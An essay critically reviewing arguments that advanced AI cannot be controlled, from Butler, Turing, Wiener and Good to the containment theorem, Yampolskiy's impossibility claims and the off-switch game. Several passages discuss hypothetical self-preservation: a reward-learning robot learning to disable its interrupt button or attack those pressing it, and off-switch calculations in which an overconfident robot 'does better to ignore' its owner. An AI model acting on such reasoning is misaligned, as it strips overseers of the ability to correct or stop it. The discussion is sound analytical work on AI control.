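| Kind of control | What the car does | What the passenger still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of the highway | Whether, when and where to stop |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder | Whether to stop |
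| Aligned | Guesses that she needs a restroom and pulls over at the first rest stop | The purpose, if the car guesses it correctly |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at the gym, because it thinks she would benefit from a workout | Nothing |

Under explicit control, the passenger decides everything. Yampolskiy considered this dangerous because a car that takes her words literally may cause a crash, and because people also give ambiguous, contradictory and sometimes malicious orders. Under delegated control, she may get where she ought to go, but the car is in charge. He concluded that humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both".

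Yampolskiy dealt with the two middle kinds of control, implicit and aligned, in one sentence, saying that they trade control against safety "without guaranteeing either". He needs cases in which the car acts on its own judgement when the passenger's is better, and these are easy to supply. If she smells burning and wants to get out, a car under implicit control may drive on for a mile looking for a shoulder. If she feels faint and wants help from people she can see by the road, a car under aligned control may take her to a rest stop ten minutes away.

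These cases show that neither kind is perfect, which is much less than he claimed. A commenter on the forum LessWrong made this objection to *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, in which Yampolskiy, von Wendt and Ellen summarized the paper. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.) The commenter accepted that controlling a superintelligence raises severe problems but denied that the arguments prove anything impossible. In the commenter's view, the arguments deal badly with two extremes of a large range of possibilities and give no support for the assertion that nothing in the rest can work.

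The commenter is right, because engineers need not choose one kind of control for every order. They could build a car that normally uses common sense but always takes one emergency command literally, much as many trains have a brake handle for passengers. The passenger who smells burning could then stop at once. She might also use the command foolishly on a highway, so some conflict between control and safety remains, but it is about as serious as the one railways already accept.

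The four kinds also leave out what happens after the AI has chosen. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a "corrigible", or correctable, AI, whose programmers expect to make mistakes and so design it to check drastic plans with people and to let people reprogram or destroy it. A corrigible car might drive to the gym unasked but still turn round when the passenger objects. The passenger would still have control in the ordinary sense, since she could stop, correct and redirect the car. Yampolskiy mentioned corrigibility only as a possible security hole, because an attacker might use it too. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns the quality of the engineering. The greater difficulty is that nobody has shown how to keep a superintelligence correctable.

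Ordinary tools also fail his standard. A cook who has complete control of a kitchen knife can still cut herself, so a knife doesn't provide both control and safety with 100% certainty. He would answer that a knife can't end the human race, and that there is "no such thing as partial safety" where extinction is possible. But then his argument depends mainly on the size of the danger, and the proof that perfection is unattainable adds little.

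### Handing over the decisions

Yampolskiy also argued that delegated control is "a safety nightmare" as well as no control at all. He was criticizing Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should carry out the wishes people would have if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Yampolskiy objected that the AI would serve these improved humans rather than present ones. Present people would probably reject its values if it introduced them suddenly, so the AI would have to overrule people or remake them. The improved humans might even decide that having children is wrong, and so cause human extinction.

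This is a good objection to letting an AI act immediately on a prediction of what people would want after ten million steps of improvement. It is weaker against a system that goes only as far as people have already agreed to, and that they can still call back.

He then tried to generalize the objection by arguing that a superintelligent adviser must by definition have different values from ours, since one with the same values would not be very useful. This confuses values with knowledge. A doctor and her patient can both want the patient to recover, and the doctor is useful because she knows more medicine. An adviser could likewise share all our aims and still tell us a lot we didn't know. Such an adviser might be very hard to build, but the definition of superintelligence doesn't rule it out.

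Yampolskiy's own example of babies also weakens his argument. Parents are far more intelligent than their babies and still look after them. He granted that babies with parents are much safer than babies without, but objected that babies are not in control. Someone who values freedom above safety may well refuse to live like that, but that is a moral choice, and he offered no proof that such a life would be unsafe.

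### The order "Disobey!"

His proof that safe explicit control is impossible takes its inspiration from Gödel's theorem and from the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is false". It has three steps:

1. Give an explicitly controlled AI the order "Disobey!"
2. If the AI obeys, it violates the order, because the order was to disobey.
3. If the AI disobeys, it violates the order too.

Yampolskiy concluded that an AI given the order "Disobey!" is not under control, whatever it does. He distinguished this order from one that nobody can carry out, such as "draw a four-sided triangle", because following the order to disobey breaks it.

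The argument proves that no system can be under explicit control if that means obeying every sentence that has the form of an order. But nobody needs control of that kind. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy 2021), a survey of such theorems, defines control as the ability of one system to bring about the states it desires by influencing another. A passenger who wants the car to stop or turn can tell it to. If she says "Disobey!", she has not described any state that she wants and fails to get, so the order is empty, like the order about the triangle, though for a different reason.

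In the halting proof, the program `q` either stops or runs forever, and the checker gives the wrong answer about which it does. The command "Disobey!" is different because it involves no fact that the AI could get wrong.

A similar order does pose a problem. Suppose the passenger says "From now on, ignore everything I tell you", and a minute later says "Stop". The car cannot obey both orders. If it obeys the first, she loses control of the car because it did what she asked. Designers can prevent this by making the car always follow the latest order. It would then be less than perfectly obedient, since it breaks an earlier order, but she could still stop it. Perfect obedience can therefore conflict with lasting control, and designers who want lasting control should give up some obedience.

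The survey largely concedes the criticism. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark the uncontrollability of AI as proven only "under degenerate conditions", meaning special conditions that hardly represent the ordinary case. They add that the proof covers only explicit control, and leave open whether people can have implicit, aligned or delegated control. They also point out that the proof applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human being, and even to a person's control over himself. A soldier cannot obey the order "Disobey!", for example, yet armies control their soldiers well enough to fight wars. Brcic and Yampolskiy find this result counter-intuitive and think it calls for a clearer idea of explicit control.

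Yampolskiy has not always been so careful outside the survey. In the journal version, published after the survey, he still promises to prove the point for all four kinds of control. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a version for general readers in Daily Philosophy, he wrote that "no version of human control over AI is achievable". He claims only that people can't "fully" control advanced AI in the abstract of the original paper.

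### Limits borrowed from other fields

Most of the paper is a survey of limits that other people had established in fields from control theory to economics. Linda Linsefors, who gave feedback on the LessWrong summary, thought this survey was among the most important parts of the paper and that the summary neglected it in favour of some of the weakest. Yampolskiy bases reductions on these limits, so for each one he has to show that controlling an AI requires what the limit rules out.

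One of them comes from control theory. The "good regulator" theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby holds that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of whatever it regulates. Yampolskiy inferred that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one. But the theorem is about the best possible regulator, and Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that a regulator can be good enough without being the best. The paper also quotes a remark about regulators that act only on errors, as a household thermostat does. Such a device can never be perfect, because it would get no signal to act on if the temperature never varied, but it can still keep a house warm.

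Yampolskiy also offered his own proof that no person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. If a person could, she could make the same decisions herself and would therefore be as intelligent as it is. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent than any person. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the proof doesn't rule out predictions that are imperfect but good enough. A patient can't predict each movement of a surgeon's hands, but she may have good grounds to expect that the operation will succeed. Similar predictions about a superintelligence would be enough for many purposes, though people would need some way to check that they were reliable.

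Some of the results he cites have even less to do with control. Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that no voting system can turn individual preferences into a collective ranking while meeting several reasonable conditions at once. This makes it hard to define "the values of humanity" for an AI to follow, but it does not prevent a government from switching off a machine. Yampolskiy also cites the physicist David Wolpert's proof that no two distinguishable devices can control each other, but people who want to control an AI don't want it to control them in return. Wolpert's other result, that no control device can work perfectly in all situations, is more relevant, but it again rules out only perfect control.

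Yampolskiy gave reasons to worry that people could not switch off an advanced AI, the power they would most need to keep, but he did not prove it. He described how a robot that learns from rewards may receive fewer of them when it is interrupted, and so learn to disable the button used to interrupt it or even to attack the people who press it. He also cited proposals for preventing this and doubted that they would work for a superintelligence. The survey lists the impossibility of interrupting an AI as unproven, because researchers have found interruption possible under some assumptions and impossible under others.

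Yampolskiy argued that one of these limits would be enough to make control impossible, and that he gave many so that some would remain if researchers overcame others. This would be right if each limit alone ruled out control. But most of them rule out a perfect version of something that only needs to be adequate, and adding more such results doesn't prove that an adequate version is impossible.

The limits might still add up as evidence. If control requires people to overcome ten separate obstacles, with an independent 80% chance of overcoming each, the probability that they overcome all ten is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%, which would be a strong reason for pessimism. But if the ten are one obstacle in ten forms, the probability is still 80%. Brcic and Yampolskiy report that the vast majority of the limits on deduction, including Rice's theorem and Turing's result, use the same basic construction,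 a system that refers to itself and contradicts itself. A way around one of them, such as letting a checker refuse whatever it can't verify, may therefore help with several others. Yampolskiy's limits from voting theory and from learning have different origins, so the true figure for any such list would lie somewhere between the two extremes, and nobody has estimated it.

### Whether people would know what they had built

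Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, answered the argument from Rice's theorem by saying that people will design the AI and won't have to control a machine that might as well have come from outer space. Yampolskiy accepted this in theory but thought it would fail in practice. He estimated that 10,000 people attend a leading machine-learning conference and at most 100 go to its workshop on safety. If safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, he reasoned, they would count as 1,000 people against 9,900 and have about a 9% chance of building the first general AI. In the other 91% of cases, people would face what he called an arbitrary AI.

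The calculation is weak because conference attendance is a poor guide to who builds the most advanced systems, and a company can employ safety researchers and other engineers on the same project. Also, a program written by engineers who ignore safety isn't arbitrary in the sense of Rice's theorem, since they still chose its design and purpose.

Yampolskiy could have made a better case without the numbers. Russell's reassurance didn't cover methods that guarantee people won't understand the result, such as simulated evolution. Engineers train a neural network on data instead of writing the rules it follows, and the paper includes a remark by Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that machine-learning systems are "notoriously opaque". If people can't understand what training has produced, their situation is closer to Russell's example of a machine from outer space than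 he would like. How close depends on how much researchers can learn about the inside of such networks, a practical question that Rice's theorem doesn't answer.

### Two arguments that need no theorem

Yampolskiy also saw no evidence that a less intelligent agent can indefinitely control a more intelligent one, so he thought that whatever controls a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent. People would then need something still more intelligent to control that controller, and so on without end.

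The regress starts only if the first step is true, and Yampolskiy did not prove it. A simple lock can stop a clever burglar, though a cleverer burglar will open more locks. People can also sometimes check an answer that they could not have found. He could fairly say that a wide gap in intelligence leaves the less intelligent side fewer methods to rely on. That claim supports the expectation that people will lose control, and it is much the same assumption that Turing needed in 1951 but did not state.

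A different argument relies on physical limits rather than undecidability. *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an AGI would have a finite number of parts for processing signals, while its hardware would interact with its surroundings in more ways than those parts could measure. The AGI would have to keep detecting and correcting its own errors, and the author doubts that any reasoning inside the system could keep all its physical side effects within bounds. The post argues that, over the long term, these unplanned effects matter more than what the builders programmed.

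When a reader on LessWrong asked where the promised logical necessity was, the reply was that the reader had in mind what machines might plan, whereas the argument concerned effects that nobody plans or tracks. This explains how control could fail but doesn't show that it must. Every controller works with incomplete measurements; the human body, for example, keeps its temperature steady without measuring most of what happens around it. Control depends on whether the system can correct errors as fast as they accumulate, and determining that would take facts about particular machines and their surroundings.

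### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy put the burden of proof on anyone who says that people can control a superintelligence. He wanted a constructive proof if possible, one that shows how to do it, and he thought the lack of any proof "speaks loudly" about the danger. *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the publisher's announcement of the 2024 book, concludes that nobody should develop AI without such a proof. In *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe, according to new book*, Courthouse News reported this as a call for researchers, companies and governments to stop developing AI.

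Builders of a dangerous thing should have to show that it is safe. Drug companies must give regulators good evidence that a new medicine is safe before they sell it, but they don't have to prove that it can never hurt anyone. Yampolskiy asks for a proof and also holds that nobody can ever supply one, so his rule is in effect a permanent ban on superintelligence. There may be good reasons for such a ban, but they would have to come from the size of the risk.

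The lack of a proof is also weaker evidence than he suggested. Early in the paper he wrote that nobody knows the status of the control problem "with any degree of confidence", but at the end he wrote that no safe design is possible. He also quoted Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that early failures to solve a problem are little evidence of how hard it is unless they produce a proof of impossibility.

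A safety method that fails with a probability of one in ten each year is much riskier than one that fails with a probability of one in a million. If these risks never change, both methods are bound to fail eventually, as Yampolskiy predicted of every safety mechanism. But the first is more likely than not to fail within seven years, while the second would take nearly 700,000 years to become that likely to fail. Both fall short of the certainty that an impossibility proof rules out, and the proof doesn't measure how far short each one falls. Brcic and Yampolskiy accept that people can obtain probabilistic guarantees even though certainty is out of reach. They ask how strong a guarantee would be enough when the stakes are so high, and compare the question to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake outweighs any probability, however small.

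In the 2020 paper, Yampolskiy recommended that governments consider limited moratoriums and partial bans on some kinds of AI rather than a complete ban. He suggested building many powerful but narrow systems instead of one general system, because people could control each of them more easily and would remain the only general thinkers. He also asked for more safety research, arguing that people can make AI safer "in proportion to our efforts". That is hard to reconcile with his statement that partial safety doesn't exist where extinction is possible, but it is the more reasonable position.

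He also insisted that people should be able to undo any decision about AI, and objected to Yudkowsky's view that programmers must eventually set the AI "irrevocably in motion". The survey supports this demand and adds that a safe system must stay open to information from people. Undoing a decision is a form of control, and it is possible only while the machine can't prevent it. By his own account, people keep control of systems less intelligent than themselves and lose it once the systems overtake them, which is an argument for deciding early.

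## How the early claims differ from the later proofs

The four early writers did not reach their conclusion independently. Turing ended his 1951 lecture with a reference to Butler's *Erewhon*. In his 1960 article, Wiener defended Butler's prediction against people who had dismissed it, and later returned to "the catastrophe foreseen by Butler". Good worked with Turing during and after the war and talked with him about intelligent machines. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than four independent forecasts would be.

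The early writers share a conclusion, but their arguments are more independent. Turing's reasons, such as machines conversing with each other and never dying, do not come from Butler. Wiener thought the machine of 1960 "very different from the image that Butler held". A mistake in Butler's reasoning about dependence therefore does not weaken Wiener's reasoning about speed.

Turing proved a theorem about what machines cannot decide and also predicted that machines would take control. The later papers use only the theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues cite three of his works, from 1936, 1948 and 1950, but not the 1951 lecture in which he made the prediction. Yampolskiy's 2020 paper cites only the 1936 work. Neither paper mentions Butler.

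### How the later papers use the early writers

Alfonseca and colleagues promised in 2016 to trace the origins of what they called the "neo-fear of superintelligence", but their history is thin. They wrote that for decades such fears were "mostly confined to the realm of fantasy", and they discussed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. They omitted three working scientists who gave reasons for the same fear, one of them in *Science*. They mentioned Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1965), in which the world's computers take command once the telephone network connects them, but not Good's chapter from the same year. They remarked that no such takeover had happened, although people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. They doubted that this practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

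"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" takes its epigraph from Turing's 1950 paper, where he says that machines often surprise him. He goes on to explain that this is largely because he does not do "sufficient calculation" to know what to expect. More calculation would have spared him most of those surprises. The quotation gives the containment theorem little support, because the theorem concerns a question that no program can answer in every case, however long it calculates.

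Yampolskiy cites early authors as evidence that AI is uncontrollable. His list of statements to that effect includes a 1971 remark by Good about who might own an ultraintelligent machine. Good thought it might be the military, but added that "the servant can become the master" and that whoever controls the machine "will be controlled by it". The remark makes Good's pessimistic note of 1998 seem less sudden than it did to Barrat. It is weak evidence about machines, because the quoted passage gives no reason, and Yampolskiy notes that the statements in his list lack "proofs or rigor". He also includes, among impossibility results, Good's 1982 opinion that defining universally acceptable ethical principles is an unsolved and "possibly unsolvable" problem, which is a weaker claim than impossibility.

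Yampolskiy puts more weight on Wiener's comment that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. He reads it as recognising a trade-off between capability and control, and compares the two to position and momentum in quantum mechanics, where greater precision about one means less about the other. Physicists can calculate the minimum uncertainty, but nobody has a comparable formula for capability and control. The two sometimes increase together, as when better brakes allowed railways to run faster trains.

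He also quotes the description of a 2018 course at Berkeley, which credits Turing, Wiener and Minsky with noticing that the objectives of intelligent machines must match people's. Wiener did make this point, but Turing did not discuss objectives when he predicted in 1951 that machines would take control.

### The six cases compared

| Author | Why people lose control | Strength of the claim | Is a superior mind needed? | Remedy |
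|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler (1863, 1872) | They come to depend on machines that competition makes them adopt | Expectation | No | Destroy all machines (1863) or the advanced ones (1872) |
| Turing (1951) | Machines outstrip human thinking | Expectation | Yes | None |
| Wiener (1960) | They learn too late what a fast machine with a badly stated goal is doing | Expectation, if people are careless | No | State goals carefully, keep the power to intervene, and think ahead |
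| Good (1959–1998) | Machines design better machines, and rival countries will not hold back | Expectation, close to impossibility by 1998 | Yes | Give machines the right aim, or have one machine under the United Nations; none in 1998 |
| Alfonseca and colleagues (2016, 2021) | No program can tell in every case whether a program will do harm | Impossibility of a guarantee | Assumed, but the theorem does not need it | None; accept a small error rate (2021) |
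| Yampolskiy (2020) | No method gives both safety and control, and a lesser mind cannot hold a greater one | Impossibility, with every method failing eventually | Yes | Narrow systems, partial bans, decisions that people can undo, more research |

Butler's argument does not require a superior mind, because people depend on machines that are merely useful. Wiener's does not require one, because a stupid machine can be fast. The containment theorem does not require one either, because a two-line program can defeat the checker.

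### Likely events and possible programs

The early writers asked what would probably happen with the kinds of machines that people were building or might soon build. Alfonseca and his colleagues proved that every checker misjudges some program, but their proof does not show whether anyone will ever write or run that program. Yampolskiy accepted their proof that the containment problem is unsolvable, "but only for arbitrary programs".

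Turing considered stating his claim in an exact form and decided that he couldn't. One might say, for example, that a thinking machine will eventually make any true statement. A machine that printed every possible statement in turn would pass that test, but its verdicts would be worthless because it would print false statements about as often as true ones. He thought only the machine's actual reactions to circumstances could prove his claim, "if indeed it can be proved at all". The exact definition of containment has a similar fault, since a guard who lets nothing out fails to meet it.

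Wiener had a related reason for dealing with particular cases. He saw little sense in playing chess as if against an "ideal, nonexisting, perfect antagonist" when the player could study his real opponent's record. In his account, Nelson drove the continental fleets from the seas because he knew how inexperienced they were, and would have fought a long, indecisive and possibly losing war if he had assumed they would fight perfectly. By the same reasoning, people responsible for an AI system should study how that system behaves and worry less about the worst program anyone could write.

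Wiener's own learning machines show the weakness of this advice, because tricks that beat them early on later stopped working. The record of a system that is still learning may be a poor guide to what it will do next year. A theorem about all programs does not go out of date. Such a theorem matters most when a capable system is searching for programs that its checker gets wrong, because the system may find one even if they are rare.

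Yampolskiy tried another way to show that possible failures would become actual ones. He argued that a general AI can make infinitely many decisions and so has infinitely many ways to fail, which means that any finite number of safety patches will leave infinitely many uncorrected. But one safeguard can cover infinitely many cases, as a fuse cuts the current whatever caused the surge. His argument is stronger for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. Wiener likewise thought failsafe devices were of little use against dangers that people had not recognised.

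### Late answers and missing answers

A question is decidable if some method always gives the right answer eventually. Wiener accepted roughly this about machines. He thought people might always be able to understand a machine's behaviour "sooner or later", but he worried that they might understand it too late.

A question can be decidable long before anyone can work out the answer, as checkers shows. In 1960 Wiener called it impossible for a player to work through every move, every reply and so on to the end. The outcome of perfect play was still decidable, because the game has finitely many positions. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his co-authors announced that it is a draw, but players in 1960 had to choose their moves without that result.

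Even if the containment theorem were false and someone built a perfect harm checker, the checker might need a month to examine a plan that the machine could carry out in an hour. The owners would have to either wait and lose the benefit of the machine's speed, or act without the checker's answer. Wiener's problem would therefore remain, and the truth of the theorem does not make it worse.

Yampolskiy rejects Wiener's concession and argues that people can never fully understand some possible minds. He reasons that a human mind has a finite number of states and that other minds can have far more. But people don't need a separate mental state for every state of the thing they understand. On most estimates, the storage in a large data centre has more possible states than a human brain, yet engineers understand it because all the cells work in the same few ways. Trained neural networks are much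 harder to understand, mainly because nobody has found a similarly short description of how they work.

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems, suits Wiener's argument better than the theory of computation does. It distinguishes two conditions that Yampolskiy lists in his survey. A system is controllable if some signal can move it into any of its possible states, and observable if its outputs reveal its internal state. Wiener's patient with ataxia has sound muscles but a problem with observation.

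Delay also matters. Suppose that a fault causes damage that doubles every minute, starting from one unit, and that once the operators notice it they can repair up to 100 units a minute. If they notice after six minutes, the damage is 64. It grows to 128 in the next minute, they reduce it to 28, and a minute later they have repaired it all. If they notice after seven minutes, the damage is 128. It grows to 256 and they reduce it only to 156, so it keeps growing however long they work. Ten times the repair capacity would give them only three more minutes to notice the fault, so in this case earlier warning helps far more than stronger repairs.

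Another result in Yampolskiy's survey, by the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, sets a minimum on the information that control requires. Each bit a controller gathers about a system can reduce the uncertainty about its state by at most one bit more than blind action could. If a machine is equally likely to be in any of eight states, and no blind adjustment narrows them down, one yes-or-no reading lets the operators narrow them to four at best. They need at least three readings to bring the machine into a single known state. Yampolskiy presents such results as further evidence that control is impossible, but they are more useful as conditions for control, because an engineer can check whether a particular system meets them.

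### Whom Gödel's theorem limits

In his 1951 lecture, Turing used Gödel's theorem to describe a limit on intelligent machines, which would sometimes fail to answer where he thought a mathematician would succeed. The containment proof uses closely related mathematics, but its limit applies to the people examining the AI, or to the program they use to examine it.

Turing could have used his own printing theorem of 1936 to argue that nobody can always foresee whether a machine will ever do some forbidden thing, but he did not. Wiener also knew about paradoxes of self-reference, and in his 1960 article he mentioned Bertrand Russell's barber, who shaves exactly those people who do not shave themselves, and so can neither shave himself nor leave himself unshaven. Wiener concluded that it is futile to look for a policy that is best at every level of sophistication at once, and he applied this to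 people as well as machines. But he based his warning on speed and badly stated purposes, and it did not depend on the paradox.

The limit also applies to an AI that designs its own successor, because the AI then has to do the checking. Yampolskiy quotes an earlier paper he wrote with Joshua Fox about Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Suppose that an AI acts only on what it can prove in such a system, and is building a successor that will do the same. To be certain that the successor will act safely, the AI would have to prove that the successor's proofs are reliable. That amounts to proving that its own system is reliable, which it cannot do within that system. Yampolskiy and Fox thought this might make it impossible for an AI to prove that its next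 generation is safe.

Good joked about a machine that refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. The economist Joshua Gans made a similar point seriously in 2018, in a passage that Yampolskiy also quotes, arguing that an AI might face a control problem if it switched on a more powerful AI. A cautious machine might therefore not set off Good's intelligence explosion, but one willing to take the risk would. People who build AI without proof of its safety are taking the same sort of risk. The theorems limit any person or machine that wants certainty about a sufficiently powerful program.

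### Dependence

Butler's argument about dependence has no counterpart in either proof. In Yampolskiy's paper, dependence appears only in quotations. The longest is from the 1995 manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology. Kaczynski thought people might drift into such dependence on machines that turning them off "would amount to suicide". He did not expect people to surrender to machines or machines to seize power. This is very close to *Erewhon*, where people fall into bondage to machines without any clash. Yampolskiy discusses dependence as a side effect of successfully building an AI that shares human values, so in his account it is a problem even when the machines work as intended.

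A perfect harm checker would not have helped Butler's manufacturers, because each engine they bought could be harmless on its own, and the harm came from all their purchases together. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe this. Suppose ten manufacturers are each considering a new engine that would earn its buyer £10,000 a year. Each engine bought also leaves fewer workers who can do the job by hand, which raises the cost of breakdowns by £2,000 a year for each of the ten firms. Whatever the others do, a firm that buys gains £10,000 and adds £2,000 to its own costs, so it is £8,000 better off. If all ten buy, each gains £10,000 and loses £20,000, leaving it £10,000 worse off than if none had bought.

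No firm in this example can improve its position by giving up its engine alone. An enforceable agreement or a tax of more than £8,000 a year on each engine would solve the problem, so the loss of control depends on the lack of such an arrangement. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out Butler's point that giving up machines becomes harder every year as the old skills die out. But a model like this can be used to ask how large the shared costs are and who could enforce an agreement, and undecidability is irrelevant to both questions.

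### Misstated purposes

Alfonseca and colleagues ended their paper with Wiener's story of the monkey's paw and his warning that if people ask for victory without knowing what they mean by it, "we shall find the ghost knocking at our door". Yet their proof assumes that people have already solved this problem and can state a perfectly reliable control strategy.

Yampolskiy cites some formal work on misstated purposes. He quotes a definition by Worley, a writer on AI alignment, under which a machine's goals match a person's over a set of outcomes if, whenever the person finds one outcome at least as good as another, the machine does too. Applying this definition to Wiener's bottle factory shows how a mistake can stay hidden. Suppose a bottle costs 10 cents to make and sells for 30, and customers will buy up to 2,000. Making 1,000 bottles earns $200 and making 2,000 earns $400, so the owner and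 a machine that maximises output agree that 2,000 is better. Making 10,000 loses $400, because it costs $1,000 and brings in only $600. The machine ranks this outcome highest, but the owner ranks it lowest. Testing only the outcomes the owner had in mind would not reveal the difference, because their goals match over those.

The machine might instead learn the owner's purposes by watching what people do. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is not enough, because the same actions fit many combinations of goals and reasoning ability. Someone who loses at chess may be a weak player who wants to win or a strong player who wants to lose. People have to supply an assumption about how well they pursue their goals, because the machine cannot get it from observation. This impossibility result addresses the problem Wiener actually raised.

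Yampolskiy also quotes the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi, who replied in 1974 to Wiener's remark about slaves. Versenyi thought that to build perfectly safe robots, their makers would have to know all their own purposes in every situation that might arise, which he considered impossible even in theory. Wiener wanted certainty about the purpose only where people could no longer interfere.

Stuart Russell's approach relies on people being able to interfere. In a 2019 essay, "The Purpose Put into the Machine", which took its title from Wiener's article, he proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others had studied such a machine in a 2017 paper, "The Off-Switch Game". Suppose a robot estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 5 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −5. If the robot simply acts, the expected value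 to her is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1. If it lets her decide whether to switch it off, and she always judges correctly, the expected value is 0.6 × 5 = 3, because she will stop the bad plan. A robot designed to do what is best for her therefore has a reason not to disable the switch.

The result depends on how sure the robot is of its plan and how often its owner chooses wrongly. If the robot is 95% sure, acting has an expected value of 4.5. If its owner makes the wrong choice one time in five, letting her decide has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.8 × 5 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 5 = 3.75, so the robot does better to ignore her. Yampolskiy quotes another limitation acknowledged in the original paper. If the robot can learn what its owner wants in some other way, it may have a reason to disable the switch, find out, and then decide.

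He objects more generally that a machine is not safely controlled if it does not know how it should do its job. But a new employee who is unsure what the customer wants, and asks before doing anything drastic, is easier to control than one who is sure but mistaken.
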